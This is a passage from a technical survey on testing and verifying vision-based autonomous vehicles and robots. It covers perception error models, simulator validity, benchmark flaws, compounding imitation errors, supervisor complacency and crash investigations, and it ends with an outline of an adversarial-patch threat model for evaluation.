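where the bracket is 1 if the action leads to $s'$ and 0 otherwise. A program called a probabilistic model checker can then compute the probability of ever leaving the taxiway. The table stays the same size however large the network is, so the method would work for a network with billions of parameters.

The table has a zero where the network would have mistaken class 1 for class 2, because this never happened in 2,101 pictures. The model therefore treats that mistake as impossible, but a mistake that happens once in a thousand pictures would still have about a 12% chance of not appearing in a sample of this size. Păsăreanu and colleagues also tried a version that computes a confidence interval for the final probability from the counts. The interval accounts for small samples but not for correlation between errors. Their model draws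 each estimate independently of the last and treats errors in distance and heading as independent of each other, though both estimates come from the same picture.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found that a single table of perception error rates was too coarse. TaxiNet estimated the heading class correctly for 91.25% of bright pictures but only 53.87% of dark ones. If half of all journeys are dark, a pooled table gives an error rate of 27.4% and a probability of about 0.0016 for five wrong estimates in a row. Separate tables give a probability of 0.021 in the dark and almost zero in bright light, for an average of about 0.010, nearly seven times the pooled figure. Watson and colleagues built one table for each condition and derived rules that bound the failure probability for any order of bright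 and dark stretches. Their method captures the correlation that lighting causes, but somebody has to list each condition and collect pictures for it. The method still treats errors within a condition as independent, so it misses correlation from an unlisted cause such as a smear on the lens.

Dividing positions and headings into a few classes can make the modelled aircraft safer than the real one. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) describes perception models meant to keep the computed probability of safety from exceeding the true one. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a check of the finished guarantee against data from the setting where the system will be used. I think this addition is more important, because even a careful lower bound for an airport in summer may be wrong for the same airport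 in winter.

#### A contract on perception error

A perception contract limits how wrong the estimate may be in each state. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, describe the simplest form, in which the true state $s$ and the estimate $s_{est}$ must satisfy

$$|s - s_{est}|^2 \le r$$

for a fixed $r$. The limit can also vary with the state. A taxiing aircraft might tolerate an error of 2 m near the centreline but only 0.5 m near the edge. The analyst first constructs a contract that fits recorded perception data, and then proves that the loop is safe for every sequence of estimates that the contract allows. The proof needs no pictures and no network, so decades of older methods for control systems apply. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) is an early example. It fits the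 centre of the allowed set to data, and then adjusts the set's size and shape so that the safety proof goes through.

A contract needs no assumption about independence, because it permits the worst allowed error on every frame, but this can make it demanding. If the distance estimate is always 2 m too high, the taxiing aircraft settles 2 m from the centreline under the steering rule, so no contract that allows a constant 2 m error can support Boeing's 1.5 m requirement. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) analyse a taxiing controller in this way. They let an imaginary opponent choose the error at every moment, within fixed limits, and compute the starting states from which the opponent can force a failure. For a steering rule this simple, they can solve the problem exactly and recover the sequence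 of errors that causes the failure. They note that the limits can always be made wide enough to include every error met in use, but wider limits make it harder to prove safety.

The safety proof's weak point is its assumption that the network obeys the contract. Tools that verify networks can't prove this, because the contract refers to the true state behind an image and the network receives only the pixels. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) therefore checks conformance on data. The proof is rigorous, but its main premise has only been observed to hold on a sample. Watson and colleagues add that if the network breaks the contract, the proof gives no probability of failure.

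Contracts can also help to set the operational design domain. The analyst starts with a wide range of conditions, looks for a contract that both fits the data and guarantees safety, and narrows the range if there isn't one. Mitra and colleagues describe a study that used this procedure to find the ranges of ambient light and sun angle in which an automated landing system is safe. They also point out that a contract can't simply serve as an alarm during operation, because the aircraft doesn't know its true state. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* presents a method that instead starts from the estimate, finds all the true states that could have produced it, and chooses the action for the riskiest of them.

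#### A network in place of the camera

The picture-generating network that Katz, Corso and colleagues trained replaces only the camera, so the controller's own network stays in the analysis. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading and two extra numbers that stand for whatever else changes between pictures, such as the visibility of a dash on the centreline. Together, the two networks turn only four numbers into a steering angle, which makes the cell-by-cell analysis feasible. That analysis allows any values of the two extra numbers at every step, so it doesn't depend on independent errors either. It proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from most starting positions, but was inconclusive for some near the edge with the nose pointing outward.

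Katz, Corso and colleagues checked how many real pictures the proof leaves out by searching, for each training picture, for the closest one the generator could produce. A distance of 1 corresponds to changing one pixel from white to black. The test exposed a bad candidate generator that produced only pictures taken between the dashes, with no dash visible. But the test compares the generator with its own training data, so it can't detect that both lack snow.

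Besides shrinking the pictures, Katz, Corso and colleagues made the proof possible by replacing their original generator with a smaller network that imitates it, as *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) notes. They also narrowed the range of the extra numbers from between −1 and 1 to between −0.8 and 0.8, because the generator often drew flawed pictures near the ends of the original range.

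### Simulators as assumptions

The "real" pictures in that study came from X-Plane 11, a flight simulator. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the generator imitates the simulator, and applying it at an airport would also depend on how well the simulator imitates the airport. A simulator can differ from the world in its physics, such as how a tyre grips a wet surface or how a cloth folds in a gripper, or in its rendering, such as glare, shadows or lidar reflections. A tester can't judge the rendering by eye, because a picture that looks real to a person can still cause a network to make errors.

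The usual check is to run the same controllers in simulation and in reality and compare their success rates. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of rates follow a straight line, with 1 for a perfect fit. Another measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), concerns the order. For $n$ controllers with real success rates $R_1, \ldots, R_n$, it is

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j |R_i - R_j| \cdot [\,i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order in simulation}\,]$$

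so zero is best, and swapping two controllers costs little if their real rates are close. Suppose three controllers succeed in 80%, 60% and 55% of real trials and in 50%, 30% and 35% of simulated ones. The simulation swaps the last two, whose real rates differ by 5 points, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3, or about 0.03. The correlation is 0.91. Both scores look good, yet every simulated rate is 20 to 30 points too low. These measures help a developer to choose the best of several controllers, but an evaluator who needs the failure rate of one controller can't get it from them.

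The newest simulators are neural networks that generate video. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) fine-tunes the video model Veo 2 on robot data. The model takes pictures from four cameras and a series of planned robot poses, and generates what the cameras would see next. The team compared the model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a controller for a two-armed robot. They then used an image editor to add a coloured cloth background, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. They built the edited scenes on real tables and repeated the comparison with five versions.

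For the best controller, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would hurt performance the least and the unfamiliar object the most. Across the changes, the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, and the MMRV was 0.06. The correlation is based on only four points, one for each kind of change, or five if the original scene is included. With so few points, unrelated numbers would produce a correlation this strong, positive or negative, at least 6% of the time. The predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, as in the invented example.

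The simulator did find important failures. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand next to it. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors lying on the keyboard. The team rebuilt both scenes with props, and the real robot made the same mistakes. But objects sometimes appeared out of nowhere in the simulation while the gripper was touching something else. The simulator was unreliable with contact and small objects in general, each run lasted only eight seconds, and people had to score the videos. A failure in a simulator like this is worth testing on a real robot, but the absence of failures is much weaker evidence, especially for tasks that depend on contact.

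*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) announces a driving simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds. The simulator produces both camera pictures and lidar data. One demonstration starts from a recorded encounter with a vehicle going the wrong way and continues with generated pictures. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* lists elephants, tornadoes and flooded streets among the scenes it can generate. Rare scenes are the main reason to want such a simulator, but they are also the hardest to validate because there are few recordings to compare them with. Good agreement with recordings of ordinary traffic doesn't show that a simulated elephant reflects laser pulses as a real one would.

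Physical tests also rest on assumptions. In *VLA-REPLICA*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a robot test that other laboratories can reproduce for about $1,050. To make results comparable, they had to fix the lighting with a photographer's light box, align each camera with a reference picture and a printed marker, calibrate every motor in the arm, and place the objects by matching a live video to a stored image. They argue that simulated benchmarks often overestimate how well robots perform, but the Veo simulator underestimated it, so evaluators have to measure the direction of the error for each simulator.

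### Robot controllers in changed scenes

Most published scores for vision-language-action models come from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects. The best models now succeed in more than 98% of its standard trials. Two extensions from 2025 test models in changed scenes, usually without training them on the changes.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies seven factors, including the camera's position, the lighting and the layout of the objects. It has 10,030 variants, including 1,599 for the camera, 1,142 for lighting and 1,525 for layout, according to *DIVA* (2026). A layout variant adds distracting objects or moves the target. The table gives success rates in per cent for two models from the original study and two from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) and *ΔWAM* (2026).

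| Model | Camera | Lighting | Layout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA | 0.8 | 8.1 | 28.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4 | 88.7 | 74.2 |
| w²VLA | 9.8 | 87.0 | 67.3 |
| ΔWAM | 60.9 | 86.8 | 58.4 |

ΔWAM succeeds in 98.2% of standard trials, so moving the camera lowers its success rate by 37 points. With the camera moved, it is still 14.9 points behind the best competitor. Changes in lighting, background and sensor noise each lower w²VLA's success rate by less than two points, but moving the camera lowers it from 88.6% to 9.8%. w²VLA still ranked fourth of fourteen models on the overall score, which π0.5 led with 84.6%. That score is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model for a robot with an adjustable camera.

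The severity of a change matters as much as which factor is changed. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) reports a fall from 90.5% at the easiest of five levels to 56.3% at the hardest. It also reports a flaw in the benchmark. For the six factors other than language, the official instruction includes a tag such as "table 1" after the task, so those tests change the wording slightly as well as the scene.

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) moves objects to test whether a model has memorised its movements. Models that scored above 90% on the standard tasks almost completely failed when the objects started in different places. On one group of tasks, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time, while OpenVLA and π0 never did. OpenVLA succeeded 25.6% of the time on the layout variants of the same group in LIBERO-Plus, so tests that change the layout can be quite different from each other. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) shows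 the same problem in its own newer model, PatchWAM, which succeeds in 98.4% of standard trials but 8.8% of trials with changed positions.

*RageVLA* (2026) reports an overall success rate of 65% on LIBERO-PRO when the count includes changed surroundings, against at most 25% for the three earlier models with comparable figures. The paper also tests directly whether the model replays memorised movements. The part of RageVLA that chooses actions receives the positions of objects as a separate input, and the researchers falsified these positions without changing the pictures or the objects. Success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. A robot replaying a memorised movement would have kept succeeding, because everything was where it had been in training. The result also means that RageVLA depends heavily on correct positions, so a contract that limits the position error would be natural to test next.

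Both benchmarks mostly change one factor at a time, whereas most of the risk in the night-crossing example came from two conditions occurring together. The benchmarks' overall scores also weight each factor by how many variants the designers made, rather than by how often a robot will encounter it. Based only on the camera and lighting results for OpenVLA-OFT, the expected success rate is 85.5% for a robot in a sunny kitchen where 90% of the changes are in the lighting and 10% are in the camera. If the proportions are reversed, it is 59.6%.

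## What must tests assume about feedback and users?

In closed-loop operation, a controller's actions affect its later observations. A test has to reproduce this feedback or assume that it makes no difference. People add feedback too, since other drivers react to an automated car, and its supervisor may pay less attention after it has driven for an hour without mistakes.

### Why small errors compound

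Many controllers learn by imitation, using recordings of an expert, such as a human driver, to learn to repeat the expert's action for each observation. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss from the network's mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the run.

Suppose a run has $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the controller departs from the expert's action at step $t$, in the states that the expert visits, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of these probabilities. Until its first mistake, the controller does what the expert would do and adds no cost. It makes that first mistake at step $t$ with a probability of at most $\varepsilon_t$. The machine may then be in a state that no recording contains. In the worst case it never recovers,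 and all $T - t + 1$ remaining steps cost 1. Therefore

$$\text{extra cost} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T - t + 1) \le T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t = T^2 \varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 1{,}000$, the bound is 1,000. The total cost of a 1,000-step run can't exceed 1,000, so the bound guarantees nothing, even though the controller agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time. At ten actions a second, the run lasts 100 seconds.

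The bound is this high because it covers the case where all the mistakes come at the start. A controller that always errs on the first step, and never on the expert's later steps, also has an average error of 0.001. If the risk is instead the same at every step and the controller never recovers, the expected number of bad steps is about 368. An open-loop test would record about one mistake in the same 1,000 steps, because it puts the car back in the expert's position after every frame.

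Errors usually compound less on real roads, because a car that drifts by 10 cm still gets a familiar picture and can steer back. But Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the number of extra mistakes does grow quadratically in some problems. In one example, a model predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. With an error rate of 0.001, it can get about 284 of 1,000 items wrong once it has to rely on its own earlier outputs.

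### Corrections from the controller's own runs

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a controller on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the controller drive, and record the states that it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

To see why this helps, imagine a run in which the controller takes the first few steps and the expert finishes. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Giving the controller one more step then adds at most $u$, and only if its action differs from the expert's. Let $\varepsilon'$ be the average probability of a difference, this time in the states that the controller itself reaches. Over all $T$ steps,

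$$\text{extra cost} \le u\,T\,\varepsilon'$$

DAgger's guarantee adds a constant to this bound and holds for at least one of the controllers it trains. If an expert can recover from any mistake at a cost of 5, then $\varepsilon' = 0.001$ and $T = 1{,}000$ give a bound of 5 plus the constant, instead of 1,000.

The improvement depends on being able to recover from a wrong action. If one wrong action can send the car over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is no better than before. The error $\varepsilon'$ may also be larger than $\varepsilon$, because the controller reaches difficult states that the expert would have avoided. Somebody also has to supply the right action for those states, which is hard to do from a recording, without feeling the car respond.

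### What open-loop scores predict

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how well networks' errors on recorded data predict their driving. They trained 45 networks to steer, saved versions of each at several stages of training, and tested them in the driving simulator CARLA. Among the half with the smallest errors, the correlation between mean squared steering error and success rate had a magnitude of only 0.39. Of two networks with similar errors, one finished most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction.

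The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recordings included moments at which the driver had to correct an artificial disturbance, and it reached 0.77 with pictures from two extra cameras facing 30° to each side. Both improvements to the test data add views of the road from a car that is slightly off course. A simpler change, scoring by absolute error instead of squared error, also helped, giving a correlation of 0.61. Absolute error gives less weight to large errors.

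Some recordings hardly test vision. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, examined nuScenes, a set of real driving recordings that researchers commonly used to compare planners. The car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of the data. A small network without cameras, given only the car's own motion and a driving command, predicted the human driver's path with an average error of 0.35 m. Two well-known camera-based models, VAD and UniAD, had errors of 0.37 m and 0.46 m when they also received the car's motion. Blanking VAD's cameras made its planned path only slightly worse. However, 2.93% of the paths planned by the network without cameras crossed the edge of the road, against 1.59% for UniAD, and the standard scores didn't measure this.

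Scoring by distance from the human path also penalises good alternatives, such as waiting two seconds before passing a parked van that the human driver passed at once. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), most entries in a competition based on the nuPlan driving data scored well on recordings, but most of the purely learned planners did not score well in closed-loop driving.

NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, checks whether a plan is safe. The model plans four seconds of driving from one recorded moment, and a simulation scores the plan while other road users follow their recorded paths:

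$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}$$

$NC$ scores avoiding at-fault collisions, and $DAC$ scores staying within the drivable area. A zero for either makes the whole score zero. $TTC$ rewards keeping enough time to avoid a collision, $C$ rewards comfort, and $EP$ rewards progress.

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published NAVSIM scores with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in CARLA. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order, was 0.90 for eight models. For distance from the human path, they report −0.36, but the seven pairs of numbers in their table give −0.14. With so few models, neither figure is clearly different from zero. The higher correlation for NAVSIM is encouraging, but it also comes from few models, and the order still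 changed. SafeDrive came third on NAVSIM, with the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but fifth on Bench2Drive, which penalises slow driving more heavily.

### Ninety-degree turns

A benchmark can rank models correctly without showing that they all fail at something basic. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) had models drive 269 junction turns from three photorealistic simulators. On NAVSIM, four of these models had planned 86% to 95% of the turns correctly under a strict rule. In closed loop, under a more lenient rule, they passed 9% to 68%, depending on the model and simulator. The recorded human drives passed 88% to 100%.

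On one of the simulators, AlpaSim, the order of the four models was the reverse of their order on NAVSIM's second version. WA-JEPA had the best NAVSIM score but passed only 9% of the turns there, while garage had the worst score and passed 54%. But garage's developers had reported results on AlpaSim, and models generally did best on the simulator that their developers had used. On another simulator, HUGSIM, WA-JEPA passed 68% and garage 51%.

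Gao and colleagues then looked for the point where a turn goes wrong. On HUGSIM, they started each turn from eight slightly different positions, headings or speeds. The same model often passed from one start and failed from another, and the two drives looked alike until the car was inside the junction. At positions from the human drive, garage's plan strayed more than 1 m from the human path in 2% to 3% of the frames inside AlpaSim's junctions. At positions garage reached by its own driving, this rose to 12%. The lower rate measures error in the expert's states and the higher rate measures error in the controller's states, the same distinction as between $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$.

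Small changes in heading often determined whether a turn succeeded. Rotating the car by 4° at the entrance made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed, but only if the rotation was towards one particular side. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm had almost no effect. Correcting each plan by the car's heading error, typically less than 2°, fixed 36 of 71 failed turns, while a correction of the same size in a random direction fixed three.

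Training on states the controller itself reached helped, as the theory suggests. Gao and colleagues retrained 5% of the parameters of a lane-keeping model from openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system. The model passed 19% of the AlpaSim turns at first, 51% after training on human recordings, and 76% after DAgger. In *RoG-DAgger* (2026), a variant of DAgger raised the Bench2Drive score of another model, SimLingo, by 5.3 points.

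Training on data from deliberate pushes off course, by contrast, taught the model mainly to recover from pushes. It recovered from 23 of 27 artificial pushes, while a control that Gao and colleagues trained for equally long without that data recovered from 14. Its pass rate on ordinary turns was no higher than the control's on any simulator, and on HUGSIM it was 17 percentage points lower. An evaluator who tests recovery only by pushing the car could therefore approve a controller that has not improved at turning.

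### Test software that steers

Closed-loop tests add software between the network and the wheels, and this software can override the network's output. Most driving models output a path, and Bench2Drive's default code converts it into steering. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (*Comfortably Stuck*, 2026) found that the code often ignored the model's path and steered towards the next point on the route instead. In some scenarios it did so in more than half of the frames.

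With this feature switched off on a subset of ten routes, UniAD's score fell from 53.42 to 19.76 and it no longer completed any route successfully, while VAD's score barely changed, from 52.37 to 52.49. A dummy controller that ignored all sensors, drove at a constant 5 m/s and steered towards the route points scored 48.57 under the default rules. Ten routes are too few for a reliable ranking, but the dummy controller scored within five points of two well-known models, so the test doesn't measure much of what their cameras contribute.

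Bench2Drive's comfort score had a different flaw. It divided the drive into one-second pieces, and a car passed every piece in which it stood still. Across eight models, the score correlated at 0.97 with time spent standing still. A report of a closed-loop result therefore needs to describe everything in the loop, including the control code, the route signal and the scoring rules. A simple check is to run a controller that ignores its sensors and see how well it scores.

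### Traffic that follows a recording and traffic that reacts

A simulator also has to decide what the other vehicles do. The simplest way is to replay their recorded movements, but a replayed vehicle can't respond to the tested car. Suppose that in a recording, a human driver went through a junction at 10 m/s with another car 15 m behind at the same speed. In the test, a cautious controller brakes at 3 m/s² for a child near the kerb. The replayed car behind keeps going at 10 m/s and hits it after 3.2 seconds. The test records a collision that any attentive driver behind would have prevented. Replay can also hide a fault, for instance if a recorded driver gave way and the controller gets through a gap that it should not have relied on.

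The usual alternative is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets each vehicle's acceleration from the vehicle directly ahead:

$$\text{acceleration} = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $a$ is the maximum acceleration, $v$ the speed, $v_0$ the speed the driver would like, $s$ the gap ahead and $s^*$ the gap the driver wants, which is larger at higher speeds and when the gap is closing fast. Under this formula, the car behind in the example would brake. But the formula leaves out vehicles to the side, eye contact and impatience.

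A planner's score on the nuPlan driving benchmark can change a lot with how the other vehicles are simulated. *CaRL* (2025) reports that Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, scored 90 in replayed traffic and 83 in reactive IDM traffic, while PDM-Closed, a planner made of handwritten rules, scored over 92 in both. In *Plan-R1* (2025), even the recorded human drive fell from 94.03 to 75.86 on one set of scenes when the traffic became reactive. The human's driving was the same in both tests, but in reactive traffic the simulator replayed it among vehicles that were no longer in their recorded places, so the human score was an open-loop result.

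Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced the formula with a neural network trained on real traffic. On a set of difficult scenes with IDM traffic, PDM-Closed beat the learned planner PlanTF by 75.19 to 60.34. With the learned traffic, PlanTF won by 73.41 to 67.33. One likely reason is that PDM-Closed uses IDM to plan its own movements, so it did best among vehicles that drove by the same rules. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) cites a similar finding by Hagedorn and colleagues, who concluded that IDM traffic makes planners look better than they are. It adds that some nuPlan scores reward staying close to the recorded human drive, which disadvantages planners that don't imitate people, however the traffic behaves.

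Learned traffic needs validation of its own. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) tested traffic models with cars that departed from their recorded paths. All the learned models caused far fewer collisions than replay did, but the model that best resembled the recordings was not always the best at reacting. A traffic model can match ordinary driving closely because vehicles seldom have to react strongly to each other, and then respond badly to the unusual move that the tester most wants to study. A careful evaluator would run the same controller with several kinds of traffic and report how much the result changes. (Opponents trained to cause failures are a separate matter, because they represent a threat and not ordinary traffic.)

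### Retraining on the system's own data

A slower kind of feedback begins after release. Developers collect recordings from the machines in use, train the next version on them, and release that version to collect more. This can work like DAgger, because the recordings contain the states the controller reaches, but only if the labels are right. A supervisor who takes over the steering provides a correction, but a mistake the supervisor doesn't notice enters the training data as an example of good driving.

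Automatic labelling can make this worse. Suppose the old network labels 10,000 night pictures that each contain a pedestrian, and it misses 500 of them. A new network that copies the old one scores 100% against these labels. A better network that also finds 300 of the missed pedestrians scores 97%, because each of the 300 counts as a false alarm. An evaluator needs pictures that people or better sensors have labelled independently.

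The mixture of situations changes too. If a car learns to avoid streets with roadworks, its recordings contain fewer roadworks. The next version then trains on fewer of them, and a test set drawn from the recordings gives them less weight. Recordings from version 1 provide only an open-loop test of version 2, even if they were made in closed loop, because version 2 would have ended up in different places. Each version therefore needs new closed-loop runs.

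### Supervisors who relax

Driver assistance systems rely on a person to catch the controller's mistakes, and so do many prototypes of automated cars. If the controller makes dangerous mistakes at a rate $r$ and the supervisor misses a fraction $m$ of them, uncorrected mistakes happen at a rate of

$$r \times m$$

The share of mistakes a supervisor misses depends on how often the controller makes them, because people watch a machine less closely if it seldom fails, an effect psychologists call complacency. Suppose a controller makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 km and the supervisor misses 1% of them. That leaves one uncorrected mistake every 100,000 km. An update then reduces the controller's mistakes to one every 10,000 km, but the supervisor now misses 10% of them, so there is still one uncorrected mistake every 100,000 km. An evaluator who measured the new controller but assumed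 the old level of attention would have predicted a tenfold drop in uncorrected mistakes.

Other systems let the driver look away until the car asks for help. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to bring itself to a stop. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 m in that time. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) found an average take-over time of 2.72 seconds across 129 studies, but the averages of individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A test based on the overall average would leave out the slow drivers the time limit is meant for. A driver who has just looked up may also take the wheel and steer before understanding the situation.

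Measuring any of this requires human subjects who don't know what is coming. Typically, participants supervise a car on a test track or in a driving simulator for long enough to get used to it. The experimenter then stages one failure and records where they were looking, when they responded and whether they crashed. Only the first failure is a fair test, because participants then expect another. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 drivers supervised a car that drove almost perfectly for about half an hour. The car then failed to avoid an object in its lane, and 21 of the drivers (28%) hit it. They had come to expect the car to deal with the object, and because they had their eyes on it, a camera that checks whether the driver is looking at the road would not have raised an alarm.

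Test participants also behave better than customers because they know somebody is watching. Evaluators therefore have to consider foreseeable misuse, which means use that the makers didn't intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour, such as a driver reading messages on a quiet motorway.

### Reference drivers

Tests also use people as the standard of comparison. If a van pulls out so close in front of a car that no driver could avoid it, it would be unreasonable to fail the controller for hitting it. A reference-driver model simulates a person to determine which collisions a driver could have avoided. The simulated driver in the guidance to Regulation 157 takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk, another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, and a further 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s².

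At 60 km/h, this driver needs about 42 m to stop. If a stationary obstacle appears 45 m ahead, the reference driver avoids it, so a controller that hits it fails the test. If the reference driver reacted one second later, they would need about 59 m, and the same collision would count as unavoidable. The reaction time is therefore part of the specification, and a developer can make a controller look better by choosing a slow reference driver.

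Waymo uses a stricter model, a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict. Like people, this model driver responds sooner to a sudden danger than to one that builds up gradually. Waymo reported in 2022 that, in simulations of a set of reconstructed fatal crashes, the model driver avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's controller avoided 75%. The simulations had to assume how the other drivers would have reacted to a car that behaved differently from the one in the real crash.

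### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its design had no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk and so relied on the assumption that bystanders cross only at crosswalks, which is false on an ordinary street.

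The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, then did nothing for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing sudden braking, and relied on the operator to act in the meantime. The car was travelling at about 69 km/h when the software detected the collision, and it hit Herzberg at about 63 km/h. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 25 km/h.

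The operator had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators as contributing factors. Uber had previously reduced the crew from two people to one, so its tests relied on the false assumption that one person would stay alert for hours while supervising a controller that usually needed no help. Uber could have tested this assumption by checking whether operators were paying attention in recordings from a camera inside the car, but it rarely reviewed them.

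### Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, while the driver remains responsible. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began an investigation in August 2021 after Teslas using Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States and sent them a software update with more warnings and checks.

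NHTSA closed this investigation in April 2024. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in most of the crashes with suitable data, the drivers braked or steered too late or not at all. Five seconds is well above the average takeover time in the studies Zhang and colleagues collected. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on attention, which relied largely on the driver's hands moving the steering wheel, were too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely. It described the result as foreseeable misuse. The assumption that a hand on the wheel, together with a warning in the manual, would keep a driver's attention on the road was wrong.

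At the same time, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because crashes had continued after the update. In October 2024 it also opened a case on Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), about crashes in sun glare, fog and dust. That case examines whether the system recognises when visibility is too poor for its cameras. In October 2025 NHTSA opened another case, covering about 2.9 million cars, after reports that cars using the system had run red lights or driven into oncoming lanes. The supervisor may have very little time to prevent such errors, since a car can cross a stop line less than a second after it should have braked.

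### Commands in other words

How well a robot follows an instruction depends on how the user words it. "Put the mug on the plate" and "could you move that cup onto the dish" ask for the same thing, and a test that uses only the first wording assumes that users will speak like the training data. LIBERO-Plus, the benchmark that changes simulated household scenes, also rewords the commands. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in about 97% of standard trials and about 80% of trials with reworded commands.

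That loss is smaller than the 41 points that OpenVLA-OFT loses when the camera moves, but further experiments in LIBERO-Plus indicated that this is because the models largely ignored the instruction. LIBERO-PRO likewise found that models made the same movements when the instruction was corrupted or meaningless. In the standard trials, the arrangement of objects often reveals the task, so a robot can succeed without using the instruction.

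A rewording test can't detect a robot that ignores its commands. A robot that always picks up the mug succeeds with every rewording of "pick up the mug", just as a network that always steers straight ahead passes the fog test. The tester also has to keep the scene fixed and ask for something else on the table, such as a bowl. A complete test would also include commands that the robot shouldn't carry out, such as a request for an object that isn't there.

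A test's definition of success can also hide problems from users. Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, asked three experts to grade 908 simulated runs that had passed an automatic check based only on the objects' final positions. In some runs, the robot had knocked into other objects, dropped things repeatedly or apparently succeeded by luck. Someone standing at the table could reasonably count several of these runs as failures.

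## Which threats should be tested, and how are they specified?

A threat model turns a reasonable but vague worry, such as "somebody might fool the car with a sticker", into something specific enough to test. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three driving programs in the CARLA simulator against a threat of this sort. Its threat model covers the first five items below, and an evaluator has to add the last two.

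- source: a person who wants the car to stop or leave its lane
- access: a copy of the network that reads the camera pictures, but not of the car's other software
- limits: one printed patch on a road, sign or building, which the attacker can't change once it is in place
- affected part of the loop: the camera picture, because the attacker can't alter the GPS or lidar readings
- hazard: the car stops where it shouldn't or drives out of its lane
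- severity: how badly people could be hurt, for instance in a head-on collision
- exposure: how often cars with this network will pass such a patch

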